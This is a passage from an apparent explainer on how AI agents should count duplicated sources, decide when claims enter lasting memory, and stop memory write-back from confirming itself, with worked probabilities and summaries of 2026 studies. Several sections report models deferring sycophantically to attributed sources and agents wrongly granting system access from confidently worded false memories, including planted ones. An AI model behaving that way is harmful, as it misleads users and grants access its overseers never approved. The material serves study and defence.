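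With the note present, Gemini Pro rejected every false claim, but it also rejected every true claim about the invented people, which a test using only false claims would have missed. Pro had accepted 64% of false claims from a single report with no note, so if it had counted the copies as one report, it should have accepted about as many with the note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was unreliable.

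A program can remove the copies before the model reads them, so the model does not have to interpret a note. In a simulated stream of news, Metales and colleagues showed each of the four models only one report from every detected group of copies. The share of copied false claims that the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most about 4. But the program detected copies by comparing wording. When three language models rewrote 200 articles each, it linked none of the rewrites to the originals.

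Attributing a claim to a source can also change a model's answer, even when no evidence backs the attribution. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) took multiple-choice questions that four models had answered correctly and added a statement supporting a wrong answer. The wrong answer stayed the same while its supposed source changed: the user, an unnamed third party, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources that agreed, or a lookup tool.

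The models followed the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user. That is reasonable if the attribution is accurate. But a user merely reporting a tool's answer influenced most of the models nearly as much as the tool itself did. A web page that attributes a claim to "several independent sources" may have a similar effect, even if its writer read only one forum post. An agent should treat such a phrase as part of the claim until it has found the sources.

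Making a model more sceptical does not solve the problem by itself, because the model may resist good evidence as well as copies. In a test that included both correct and incorrect suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts that discouraged deference to the user lowered adoption of both the user's and the credible source's suggestions.

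### Several agents reading one feed

Developers sometimes run several agents on the same question and take a vote. If all the agents read the same material, their votes are not fully independent. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested this with truthful social media posts about real events. Together, the posts suggested a rumour that none of them established.

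In one example, posts about a siege at a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people. Agents concluded that there were 13 hostages, although the posts did not establish that all 13 people were hostages. Across 1,090 rumours, 12 of the 14 models tested accepted unsupported claims more than 65% of the time.

The researchers ran five separate agents on each feed and combined their answers by majority vote or by having another model review the five reports along with the posts. Acceptance stayed above 50% with both methods. The agents read the same posts and tended to fill the same gap in the same way, even though they had not copied one another.

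Checking the evidence helped more. For each claim, a program looked for a post that supported it directly, without an added assumption, and warned the model if it found none. The four models tested with this check made the right decision 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more often. The equivalent check for the database claim would be to ask whether any page directly records that the maintainers ended support, or whether the agent inferred it from a connection error and a complaint.

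### An audit for an agent

These results vary too much between models, prompts and kinds of text for a developer to assume that an agent counts evidence correctly. The developer can test this by giving the agent a small set of reports and changing them one step at a time. The reports should be about an invented library, so that the model cannot answer from training. The developer should supply them directly, to separate weighing evidence from finding it, which EchoSpec tests.

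Suppose the agent starts with one forum post stating that the library has dropped support for the database. If the prompt gives even prior odds and a reliability of 70% for each origin, the correct answers are:

| Reports added to the forum post | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Three exact copies | 0.70 |
| Three copies in different words, on different sites | 0.70 |
| An independent release note in different words | 0.845 |
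| An independent release note in nearly the same words | 0.845 |
| An independent release note that lists the database as supported | 0.50 |

Adding copies should not change the agent's answer, but adding a report with an independent origin should. An agent needs to pass both tests, because one that ignores all new reports would pass the first. The table also varies wording and origin separately. If the agent is more confident after reading reworded copies than exact ones, or less confident when two independent reports sound alike, it is judging independence by wording. If the prompt does not say how reliable the reports are, the exact numbers no longer apply, but the answers should still move in the same directions.

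In a controlled version of this test, Shao and colleagues replaced one report with either a new report, an exact copy, or a paraphrase. Opus and Sol responded to the new report by exactly the right amount and treated copies and paraphrases almost identically. Haiku responded to the new report 1.2 to 2.8 times as strongly as it should have.

The developer should also ask the agent which reports share an origin, then, in a separate session, show it the same reports and ask only how probable the claim is. An agent that fails the first task needs better provenance records. If it passes the first but fails the second, as GPT-5.5 did with the medical papers, more provenance may not help unless an instruction or a program makes the agent use it.

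#### Comparing Brier scores

Before adopting an instruction such as "count each source once", the developer should check whether it makes the agent's probabilities more accurate. A standard measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), averaged over many claims. Lower scores are better. If an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.8, it scores 0.04 on that claim if it is true and 0.64 if it is false.

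The developer doesn't need to know the correct probability of each claim, only whether it was true. Let *b* be the correct probability given the evidence and *q* the agent's answer. The expected Brier score is

*b*(1 − *b*) + (*q* − *b*)²

The first part comes from uncertainty that no agent could remove. It is the same with and without the instruction, so the difference between the two average scores equals the difference in the agent's own errors.

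For the five reports about the database, the correct probability is 0.845. An agent that counts all five as independent answers 0.986 and has an expected score of 0.151. An agent that counts them all as one answers 0.70 and has an expected score of 0.152. The best possible expected score is 0.131. Overcounting and undercounting score almost the same here, so an instruction that turned the first mistake into the second would not improve the score, even though the agent would seem more careful.

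The developer needs a fair number of test claims because individual outcomes are noisy. Suppose an instruction corrects the agent's answer from 0.986 to 0.845 on claims like this one, an expected improvement of 0.02. With 100 independent claims, the 95% margin of error would also be about 0.02, and 400 claims would halve it. The set should mix true and false claims, and include both copied reports and related but separate ones, in roughly the proportions the agent will meet in use. Otherwise, an instruction that helps with copies could score well in the test but do harm in use.

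The test should also use the agent's real prompt and answer format. When Shao and colleagues asked the models for a bare number with no visible reasoning, Haiku's exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The two runs were also made at different times, so the format may not explain the whole drop. A developer who changes the model or the prompt should repeat the comparison. Running the full set of 14,400 questions cost between $0.43 and $80 per commercial model.

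#### Testing what happens next

Two agents can give the same probability and still differ in how easily new evidence would change their minds. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at the start. The best estimate of the chance of heads is 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the first estimate to 0.60 but the second only to 0.51.

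Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this difference to measure how heavily nine open-weight models weighed the evidence behind a belief. The models read 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, and then saw new tosses. An ideal reasoner would give the old evidence a weight of 64 tosses in both cases. The models gave the list a weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the count a weight of 9 to 151, depending on the model. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

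The audit should therefore continue after the agent gives the right answer. Once the agent has reached a probability of 0.845 from two origins, the developer can add an independent report that contradicts them, which should lower the probability to 0.70. The same report should also lower it to 0.70 if the agent reached 0.845 after reading the forum post, its three copies and the release note. If the probability barely changes in the second case, the agent is still counting the copies as separate evidence, even though its earlier answer was correct.

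Li and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When a reasoning step included the counts before the new tosses arrived, the models gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in both forms. But they followed the written count even when it was wrong. An agent could similarly write "two origins, five reports" beside its probability for the database claim, provided it has checked which reports share an origin.

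## Deciding when a claim may enter lasting memory

After an agent estimates how probable a claim is, it must decide whether the claim is probable enough to store as a lasting belief. Researchers call this decision admission or promotion. The right cutoff depends on how much harm would come from storing a false claim compared with leaving out a true one.

### A threshold from two costs

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *F* the cost of storing it if it is false, and *M* the cost of leaving it out if it is true. Storing the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving it out has an expected cost of *pM*. Storing is therefore better when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which means

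*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

Suppose a false note about the database would waste nine hours of work, because a later session would start moving the project to another database. Leaving out a true note would waste one hour, because a later session would have to investigate again. The threshold is then 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

The forum post and its three copies give a probability of 0.70. An independent release note that is right 90% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the odds from 2.33 to 21 and the probability to about 0.955.

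| Evidence | Probability | Expected cost of storing | Expected cost of leaving out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post and three copies | 0.70 | 2.7 hours | 0.7 hours |
| The same, plus the release note | 0.955 | 0.41 hours | 0.955 hours |

The agent should store the claim only after it finds the release note. If it had counted the forum post and its copies as four independent reports, it would have reached 0.967 and stored the claim too early.

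Computer scientists use the same rule to classify things when some mistakes are worse than others. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that the best decision can go against the more probable answer. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of 90 and 10 would also give a threshold of 0.9.

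Elkan also warns against measuring gains and losses from different baselines. If a developer counts the hour that a true note saves both as a gain from storing it and as a loss from leaving it out, the threshold falls to 9/11, or about 0.82, and the agent will store claims it should have left out.

The philosopher Dorst derives a similar threshold for belief in general in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*. Dorst assigns a true belief a positive value, a false belief a negative value, and suspended judgement zero. A person who wants accurate beliefs should then believe whatever is probable enough, and Dorst argues that the cutoff can vary with the claim and the context. An agent can likewise demand more evidence for a note about deleting backups than for one about formatting code.

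Some philosophers object that a high probability is never enough for belief. If you hold one of 1,001 lottery tickets, yours will almost certainly lose, yet many of these philosophers deny that you should believe it will lose. Dorst replies that people naturally say "I think it will lose" in such cases.

A threshold limits the risk from each note separately, but a task may depend on several notes. If three notes each have a 0.95 probability of being right and their errors are independent, the probability that all three are right is only about 0.86. An agent should therefore store each note with its probability, so that it can tell when a plan depends on too many uncertain notes.

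### Checking again before acting

How much harm a false note does depends on what the agent later uses it for, which the agent may not know when it stores the note. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address that an agent stored 60 days ago. The agent can reasonably send routine printed documents there without checking the address, but should confirm it before sending something valuable.

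They prove that as the harm from acting on a false memory increases, the best decision can change from acting at once to checking first, and then to declining without checking. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that the library has dropped support. The agent loses 10 hours if it declines to act, and a connection test takes one hour and is right 95% of the time.

| Cost of acting on a false note | Best decision |
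|---|---|
| Less than about 41 hours | Act without testing |
| About 41 to 3,220 hours | Test, and act only if the test confirms the note |
| More than about 3,220 hours | Decline without testing |

Staying on the library's old version might belong in the first row, and moving a company's live data to another database might belong in the second. In the last row, the test isn't worth running, because even a confirming result would leave a 0.3% chance of error, which is too high.

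Wang and colleagues built a gate that runs a check only if the result could change what the agent does, looking one or two checks ahead. On 640 test cases, its checks cost 34% less than those of a fixed policy with the same information. Neither approved a harmful action, and the new gate allowed slightly more actions (44% instead of 39%). An agent can therefore base its threshold for storing a note on the note's likely uses and leave unusually risky uses to a later check.

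### When one source is enough

A single source can be enough if it is in a much better position than others to know. Users are the best source on their own preferences, so an agent that is told "I always prefer dark mode" can store this without a second source.

Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, distinguish questions that the user can settle from those that need an outside source. Their benchmark gives a model a possible memory and a later situation, then asks it to choose one of four responses:

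| Possible memory | Later situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The user always prefers dark mode | Setting up a new workspace | Store it |
| The user wants APA citations in this report | Writing an unrelated report | Limit it to the first report |
| A restaurant is open tonight | Planning a visit next month | Check an outside source |
| The user wants something done "like last time" | Several earlier documents fit | Ask the user |

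On 70 test items, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the correct response 63% of the time when given short definitions of the four responses and 86% when given written rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 81% of the time when it named a response, but 53% when it had to call a memory or search tool instead. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the tools may not explain the whole drop. Developers should still test what an agent writes to memory as well as what it says it would write.

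A direct observation can also be enough on its own. If the agent's connection test is right 95% of the time, a failed connection raises the claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.95, which is above the threshold. The note should include the version and driver the agent tested.

An authoritative record can be enough for the facts it settles. The release note settles whether the maintainers promise to support the database, but not whether a connection will work. If the note is right about the connection only 90% of the time, it raises the claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the threshold at which storing the claim and leaving it out have the same expected loss.

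One sentence can contain claims that need different treatment. The system in *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) splits "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" into a preference and a factual claim. Similarly, if a user says they avoid a library because it dropped support for their database, the agent can store the preference at once and check the claim about the library. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a learned admission policy in which the kind of claim was the most influential factor.

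### When several sources are not enough

Independent sources can all be correct when published and later become outdated. If the maintainers restore support in a later version, a note that "the library does not support the database" becomes false, however many people confirmed it. The agent should therefore store the version and date with the claim, because a note that version 5.0 dropped support would still be true.

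The agent can lower its confidence over time in claims that can change. In Singh's memory system, the probability of a belief drifts back towards uncertainty when it receives no new evidence, at a rate that can differ for each kind of fact. Suppose a yes-or-no claim starts at a probability of 0.955 and loses 1% of its distance from 0.5 each day. It falls below 0.9 after 13 days, and the agent should then check it again before relying on it.

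A claim can also be true but apply only to certain people or situations. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes to decide quickly once a workable option exists. An agent should not apply that preference to a decision that affects a group, whose members may want to be more careful. More evidence about the user's habits would not make the preference apply to anyone else.

*Memory Is a Derivation* points out that combining two true facts can produce an unsupported claim. For example, the agent might have good evidence that a developer's connection failed and that the new version removed an old driver. A note that the connection failed *because* of the removal needs its own evidence, since the developer might have mistyped a password.

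### Two sources or a probability

A developer could avoid calculating probabilities by requiring two independent sources for every claim. The table compares this rule with a probability threshold of 0.9. Unless otherwise noted, the agent starts from even odds.

| Evidence | Probability | Two-source rule | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post and three copies | 0.70 | Leave out | Leave out |
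| Two independent forum posts | 0.845 | Store | Leave out |
| Two independent forum posts, for a claim that began at 10% | 0.38 | Store | Leave out |
| Three independent forum posts | 0.927 | Store | Store |
| Forum post and independent release note | 0.955 | Store | Store |
| The agent's own test | 0.95 | Leave out | Store |

The two-source rule treats all sources and claims alike, so it accepts a claim backed by two weak sources but rejects one backed by a single strong source. Starting from even odds, two equally reliable, independent sources that agree raise a claim's probability to 0.9 only if each is right at least 75% of the time. The rule also has to count two partly dependent sources as either one or two, while a probability estimate can give them a weight in between.

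A fixed rule is still useful when the agent's probabilities are unreliable. It is easy to audit, and a source cannot satisfy it just by sounding confident. A developer can combine the two approaches by requiring two origins for ordinary factual claims and making explicit exceptions for user preferences, direct observations and authoritative records.

Intelligence analysts have long used a more detailed scheme called the Admiralty system, which began in British naval intelligence and which NATO later adopted. It grades the source and the information separately:

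| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth cannot be judged |

A report from a usually reliable source that conflicts with everything else the analyst knows might get B5. The forum post might get F3, because the agent knows nothing about the poster but finds the claim possible. The three copies would not raise the grade to F1, because confirmation must come from an independent source. If the release note confirms the claim, the grade becomes F1, though the poster's reliability is still unknown.

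Grading the source and the claim separately keeps an agent from rejecting a well-confirmed claim because a stranger made it, or accepting an implausible one because the source is usually good. The grades also distinguish a source with a bad record from one with no record. But they have no fixed probabilities, so an agent cannot multiply them or compare them directly with a threshold of 0.9. It could keep them as a readable summary beside its own probability estimate.

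### GovMem

Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, tested an admission system called GovMem on claims that agents had drawn from records of their own work. It has four steps:

1. Combine similar observations into one candidate memory, and keep a record of where each came from.
2. Estimate how much independent support the candidate has. Observations that share a prompt, a tool, earlier text or a parent event do not count separately.
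3. Search for evidence against the candidate and check where it applies.
4. Store the candidate, reject it or send it to a person for review.

The main measure is false promotion, the share of stored memories that the system should not have stored. In a simulation that mixed sound claims with copied, outdated and out-of-scope ones, storing whatever agents repeated gave a rate of 0.597. Counting different sources without checking their independence did no better, with a rate of 0.625. GovMem reduced the rate to 0.040 and still stored 96% of the sound claims, while sending 15% of candidates to review. The simulation favoured GovMem because it contained the kinds of clues the system is built to detect.

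The researchers then tested 120 candidates from 79 records of agents' work and reports in their own project. Human reviewers judged 67 of the candidates safe to store.

| Method | Stored | Wrongly stored | Sent to review | Safe memories stored, out of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the sources and scope | 105 | 39 (37.1%) | 5 | 66 |
| Ask GPT-5.5 to judge | 72 | 7 (9.7%) | 45 | 65 |
| Review everything without independent support | 61 | 2 (3.3%) | 59 | 59 |
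| GovMem | 31 | 1 (3.2%) | 83 | 30 |

GovMem reduced the rate of false promotion from 0.371 to 0.032, but sent 69% of the candidates to review. A simpler rule was nearly as safe and needed less review. It sent every candidate without independent support to a person and checked the sources and scope of the rest. On 35 held-out candidates, GovMem's false promotion rate was 0.111 (95% interval 0 to 0.375).

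Whether GovMem is worth the extra review depends on the reviewers. If nobody reviews the doubtful candidates and the agent leaves them out, GovMem loses 37 safe memories and the simpler rule loses 8. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong memory and 1 for each missing one, GovMem's total is 46 and the simpler rule's is 26. If reviewers are always right and review takes almost no effort, the totals are 9 and 18, so GovMem is better. This comparison is only a rough guide because GovMem stored just one wrong memory and the simpler rule two.

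Independent support alone did not make a candidate claim safe enough to store at a threshold of 0.9. In a subset of 83 candidates, 15% of those with independent support were still unsafe. All seven candidates of unknown origin were unsafe, which is a reason to leave such claims out of memory until the agent has traced their origin.

GovMem did much worse on records from outside the project. Qi and colleagues collected candidates from two public coding agents and selected 133 for close human review. These were 72 that GovMem's test for independent support had approved, 11 that had passed a stricter verification check, and 50 borderline cases. Reviewers found none of them safe to store automatically. They rejected 114, including all 11 from the stricter check, and marked 19 as needing further review.

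Many of these candidates were not useful general claims. Some treated routine output from a testing program as proof that a claim was true, while others described failed edits, listed files or recounted what an agent had tried on a single task. The two reviewers gave the same initial label to only 59% of the candidates, mostly because they disagreed about whether to reject a candidate or review it further, and they never both marked the same candidate safe. However, the researchers chose the 133 candidates because they were likely to expose problems, so a typical set might contain some safe memories.

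### Admission to a shared memory

When several agents share one memory, an error that one agent stores can mislead the rest. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures this.

One part has 400 fixed test cases, in which storing a claim counts as correct only if two independent sources support it. It therefore measures agreement with that standard rather than whether the stored claims are true. The best hand-written rule gave the correct action in 37% of cases, while simple statistical models trained on similar cases did so in about 65%.

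The other part runs a team of six agents for six rounds. Each agent reads the documents it receives and the shared memory, then proposes claims. For each claim, an admission policy decides whether to store it, request more evidence, keep it private or abstain. Afterwards, a model answers a question using only the shared memory. In one scenario, two agents read conflicting web pages about who heads a county board, and an official record settles the question two rounds later.

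The researchers ran 100 such configurations with each of four models, including Claude Opus 5, using only invented facts. The table shows the range across the models. Correct answers are given as a share of the scenarios that contained a true answer.

| Admission policy | False answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Language model as judge | 19–45% | 40–78% |
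| Two independent sources | 11–18% | 17% |
| Authoritative source with no contradiction | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The two-source rule prevented many false answers mainly by storing very little. It stored 12–31% of the false claims and only 5–13% of the true ones. In the 60 basic configurations, it stored nothing. One likely reason is that the rule checked only the sources a claim cited, while the supporting documents often went to different agents.

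The rule that required an authoritative source did best overall, but it relied on accurate labels. The researchers tested this by giving one agent a false claim and a copy of it:

| Form of the copy | False answers with two-source rule | False answers with authoritative-source rule |
|---|---|---|
| Word for word | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded, labelled as a web page | 68% | 0% |
| Reworded, labelled as an official record | 75% | 70% |

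The researchers also tested the two-source rule with a perfect record of which documents were copies. The rule then rejected every copy, but it still stored a false claim 95% of the time when a second source stated the claim independently.

When a false claim was the only relevant belief in memory, the answering model repeated it 97–99% of the time. When memory also held a true belief, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of cases and both answers in another 29%. This comparison comes from one type of scenario, but it suggests that an agent should keep a rival claim visible until it has settled the question.

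### Storing a claim as provisional

An agent can store an uncertain claim as provisional, with its evidence attached, as a reminder to check the claim before using it in later sessions. This preserves a useful lead without recording it as fact.

Suppose checking a provisional note takes half an hour and always gives the right answer. With the earlier costs of nine hours and one hour, storing the forum post's claim as provisional costs 0.5 hours. Leaving it out costs 0.7 hours on average, and storing it as fact costs 2.7. In general, if a check costs *k*, a provisional note is the best choice when

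*k*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *k*/*F*

A provisional note is the best choice here when the claim's probability is between 0.5 and about 0.944. The threshold for storing a claim as fact has risen from 0.9 to about 0.944 because the agent can now keep a probably true claim as a provisional note, with a smaller expected loss of time. The release note still raises the database claim's probability above the new threshold. If a check took more than 0.9 hours, a provisional note would never be the best choice.

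Before the agent finds the release note, its provisional record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 5.0 of the library has dropped support for the database |
| Status | Provisional, with a probability of 0.70 |
| Evidence for | One origin: a forum user's connection error. Three blog posts copied it |
| Evidence against | None found |
| Other explanations | Wrong password or outdated driver |
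| What would settle it | The release note, or a connection test with a current driver |
| When to check | Before upgrading the library or changing the database |

The record should link to the original pages as well as the agent's summary of them. *Memory Is a Derivation* notes that when a model attaches evidence to a memory, it can omit earlier evidence that supports the memory. A later check of only the attached evidence might discard a sound memory.

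The Belief Memory system similarly keeps rival explanations. If a service repeatedly fails to respond, an ordinary memory may record that it is broken, and the agent may never try it again. Belief Memory can also record that the service may be temporarily limiting requests, and it shows the agent both explanations with their probabilities. In a simulated household, agents completed about 60% of tasks with this memory and 29% when Liao and colleagues replaced it with one that kept a single conclusion. When the researchers planted false conclusions, the system corrected nearly twice as many as a memory without probabilities.

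However, its probabilities are not ready for use with a storage threshold. A language model estimates the strength of each observation, and the researchers describe the results as confidence scores rather than calibrated probabilities. New conclusions start between 0.7 and 0.9. If a later observation supports a rival, the old conclusion drops to 0.25, however much evidence it had before. One careless blog post could therefore displace a claim that rested on a release note and a successful test.

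An agent can avoid this by recalculating the probability from the listed origins whenever new evidence arrives. Another copy of the forum post would leave the database claim at 0.70, while the release note would raise it to 0.955 and change its status from provisional to stored. This works only if later sessions preserve the word "provisional" when they summarise or rewrite the note.

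## Keeping a stored belief from confirming itself

An agent can make its own copies of a claim just by using its memory. Suppose it has read only the forum post and the three blog posts, and stores a note that the library may have dropped support for the database.

1. In a later session, the agent retrieves the note while planning an upgrade.
2. It writes a summary of the session, which includes the sentence "version 5.0 does not support our database".
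3. It stores the summary as a new record. This step is called write-back.
4. The next search of its memory returns both the note and the summary. They have different dates and wording, so they look like two sessions that reached the same conclusion.
5. The agent relies on both records and writes another summary.

After six rounds, the memory contains seven records of the claim, all from one forum post. The claim's probability should still be 0.70, but an agent that applied the likelihood ratio once per record would get 0.997.

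An agent that keeps only one running summary can make a similar mistake. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *KEEPER* that each new version of such a summary starts from the previous one, so a claim can reappear without the agent working it out again. They followed the claims in one agent's run and found that some false ones persisted even after the agent had observed evidence against them. This shows why agreement with an earlier version is not evidence, though one run can't show how common the problem is.

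### Removing what was already shared

Engineers encountered this loop in sensor networks and called it data incest. McLaughlin, Krishnamurthy and Challa (2003), in *Managing data incest in a distributed sensor network*, define it as using identical information several times as if it were independent. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) explains one cause, a loop in the network. A participant sends out an estimate, others include it in theirs, and the participant then treats their estimates as new information. Stone Soup's programming tutorial *Avoiding Data Incest* gives an example without a loop, in which one sensor's data reach a computer by two routes.

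The remedy is to remove the shared information before combining the estimates. For two agents that start from even odds, the calculation is:

combined odds = first agent's odds × second agent's odds ÷ odds from the evidence they share

Suppose the first agent has read the forum post and tells the second that its odds are 2.33. The second runs a connection test with a likelihood ratio of 19, gets odds of 44.3, and sends that back. If the first agent multiplies 44.3 by its own 2.33, it counts the forum post twice and gets odds of 103, a probability of 0.990. Dividing 103 by the shared 2.33 gives the correct odds of 44.3, a probability of 0.978. If the second agent had run no test, it would have sent back 2.33, and the same calculation would have left the first agent's probability at 0.70.

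Robots can do this with a channel filter, which *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) describes as a running estimate for each pair of robots, based only on the data the two have already shared. *Conservative Filtering for Heterogeneous Decentralized Data Fusion in Dynamic Robotic Systems* (2022) lists the conditions under which the standard filter gives each robot the best possible estimate, including that the robots communicate at every step without delay and that data does not return to its sender through other robots. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) notes that in more general networks, each robot has to track the history of every piece of information it sends or receives.

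An agent cannot always remove double counting exactly. In an example from *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013), a participant receives two estimates that both include the same two earlier ones. It can subtract the earlier estimates only if it also received both of them directly.

An agent's written notes have the same problem. If the agent writes only that support is "almost certainly gone", it cannot tell in a later session how much of that confidence came from the forum post. The agent can avoid this by listing the evidence in the note, as in the provisional record of the database claim.

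### The Memory Echo study

In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of write-back in four memory systems (A-MEM, Mem0, CoM and LangMem). For each of 190 questions from existing benchmarks, they stored a wrong answer taken from a different question in the same benchmark. For a question about where a woman had moved from, for example, the stored answer was "abstract art" instead of Sweden.

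Each question had three versions of the memory's history. In one, the system stored the wrong answer once and did nothing more. In another, it also retrieved the answer six times without writing anything. In the third, it wrote a new record of the answer after each of the six retrievals. The researchers then added the same verified correction to every memory, ran 30 more queries without writing, and asked for a final answer.

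They measured the share of the retrieved records that the wrong answer occupied, on a scale from 0 to 1. The record at rank *r* has a weight of 1/log₂(*r* + 1), so records near the top count for more. Each record's contribution also depends on its similarity to the original wrong answer. In a list of four, the weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43, which sum to 2.56, so a single wrong record at the top scores 1/2.56, or 0.39.

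| | Stored once | Retrieved six times | Retrieved and written back six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of the wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Exposure before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
| Final answers that repeated the wrong answer | 0% | 0% | 20–23% |
| Final answers that were correct | 98% | 98% | 64–68% |

Retrieval alone had no effect, but write-back more than doubled the wrong answer's exposure in all four systems. Adding a correction reduced exposure only to 0.70–0.72, and exposure was still 0.65–0.67 at the last of the 30 queries. The six written-back records remained in place and kept competing with the correction.

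The exact figures probably depend on the test's design. In Li and colleagues' examples, the written-back records repeat the question word for word and the other records are unrelated filler, so the wrong answer was bound to rank highly. Three of the four systems had identical exposure at all 30 queries, so they are not really separate confirmations of the result. Li and colleagues also don't estimate how often agents in ordinary use write back wrong answers. But the three histories differed only in what the system did with the wrong answer, which is good evidence that writing, rather than reading, caused the increase.

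### Three stages of protection

Li and colleagues tested a remedy that changes which records the model sees and leaves the stored ones alone:

1. **Family:** The model sees at most one record from each family of records that share an origin.
2. **Provenance:** If a verified correction has replaced a claim, its old records stay in storage but cannot support an answer.
3. **Authority:** The model receives instructions to prefer verified facts. A program then checks its answer against them and can replace it with a short verified passage.

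The remedy raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6. Three other ways of ranking or filtering the same records reached about 86% with DeepSeek. The researchers also tested the stages separately with DeepSeek:

| Stages in use | Correct answers | Answers that repeated the old claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 10.6% |
| Family only | 65.1% | 9.5% |
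| Provenance only | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| Family and provenance | 63.7% | 1.2% |
| Family, provenance and verified evidence | 91.2% | 3.1% |
| All of these and the final answer check | 92.0% | 2.8% |

Limiting each family to one record, on its own, made the answers worse because it also removed useful context. Excluding outdated records nearly stopped the model from repeating the old claim but did not give it the right answer. Accuracy rose only when the system also supplied verified evidence, so much of the improvement came from giving the model the correct answer.

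The remedy therefore depends on accurate information about the records. The benchmark supplied the family labels, which a real agent would have to record itself. Errors in those labels did little harm, and the remedy still raised accuracy from 59.9% to 63.0%. But when the correction was missing or unreliable, the remedy lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%, because it withheld old records without providing a replacement. It also lowered accuracy on travel-planning tasks from 78.5% to 69.0%. The model had not been repeating old answers in those tasks, so the remedy only removed information the model could use.

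An agent can trace its own copies more easily than it can trace copying among blog posts, because it makes the copies itself and knows where each one came from. When it writes a summary based on the forum post, it can immediately give the summary the post's family label.

### When a guess is stored as a fact

Write-back can change how certain a claim sounds as well as how often it appears. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that use a language model to extract facts from conversations. Given a casual remark that a user called Alice had been promoted to administrator, both stored it as an established fact for all five wordings Kwon tried. A simpler memory kept the original phrasing because it stored the conversation word for word.

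Kwon then tested agents that decide whether to grant requests for system access. Alice was really a "viewer", with few permissions. The table shows how often five models wrongly granted her requests, depending on how the memory described her.

| Wording in memory | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| A flat statement that Alice is an administrator | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 47–81% |
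| The same, falsely attributed to an official record | 81% |
| Alice is "reportedly" an administrator | 68–81% |
| Alice is "probably" an administrator | 0–40% |
| A statement that the claim was recorded but never verified | 0–1% |

The 81% figure recurs because of the mix of requests. Naming the source made almost no difference, and four of the five models treated claims marked "reportedly" as if they were unqualified. "Probably" worked much better, though the weaker models sometimes ignored it too. In a later test, GPT-5.4 mostly discounted hearsay, so some of this weakness may disappear in stronger models.

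Adding a warning to a statement that already sounded certain was less reliable. After mem0 rewrote the remark as a fact, an "unverified" tag reduced wrong grants from 72% to 28–52%. An instruction not to trust the memory stopped wrong grants in the access tests, but the agents then referred every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct.

Two other changes worked better. When Kwon told the extraction model to preserve the speaker's uncertainty, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and agents could still act on statements that had been confident from the start. When agents could also consult a directory that listed Alice's real permissions, the three models tested made every decision correctly, even when the memory stated the false claim flatly. The directory was always right in this test, so the result does not show what would happen if both sources were wrong.

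This can happen without an attacker. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator but lost the role in a session the agent never saw. Both products kept the old statement as a current fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Someone who can write to the memory could also lie confidently, and preserving the original wording would not help.

The agent should therefore put its doubt about the database in the claim itself. "Version 5.0 may have dropped support" is safer than "Version 5.0 has dropped support" with "provisional" in a separate field, because a later summary might copy the sentence without the field.

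### Withdrawing a belief when its origin fails

An agent also needs a way to handle conclusions whose evidence turns out to be wrong. The truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979 stores the justifications for each belief, and when a justification fails, it withdraws the beliefs that no longer have any support. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PACMI* that Johan de Kleer's 1986 version tracks the sets of assumptions under which each belief holds, so a program can consider several possibilities at once.

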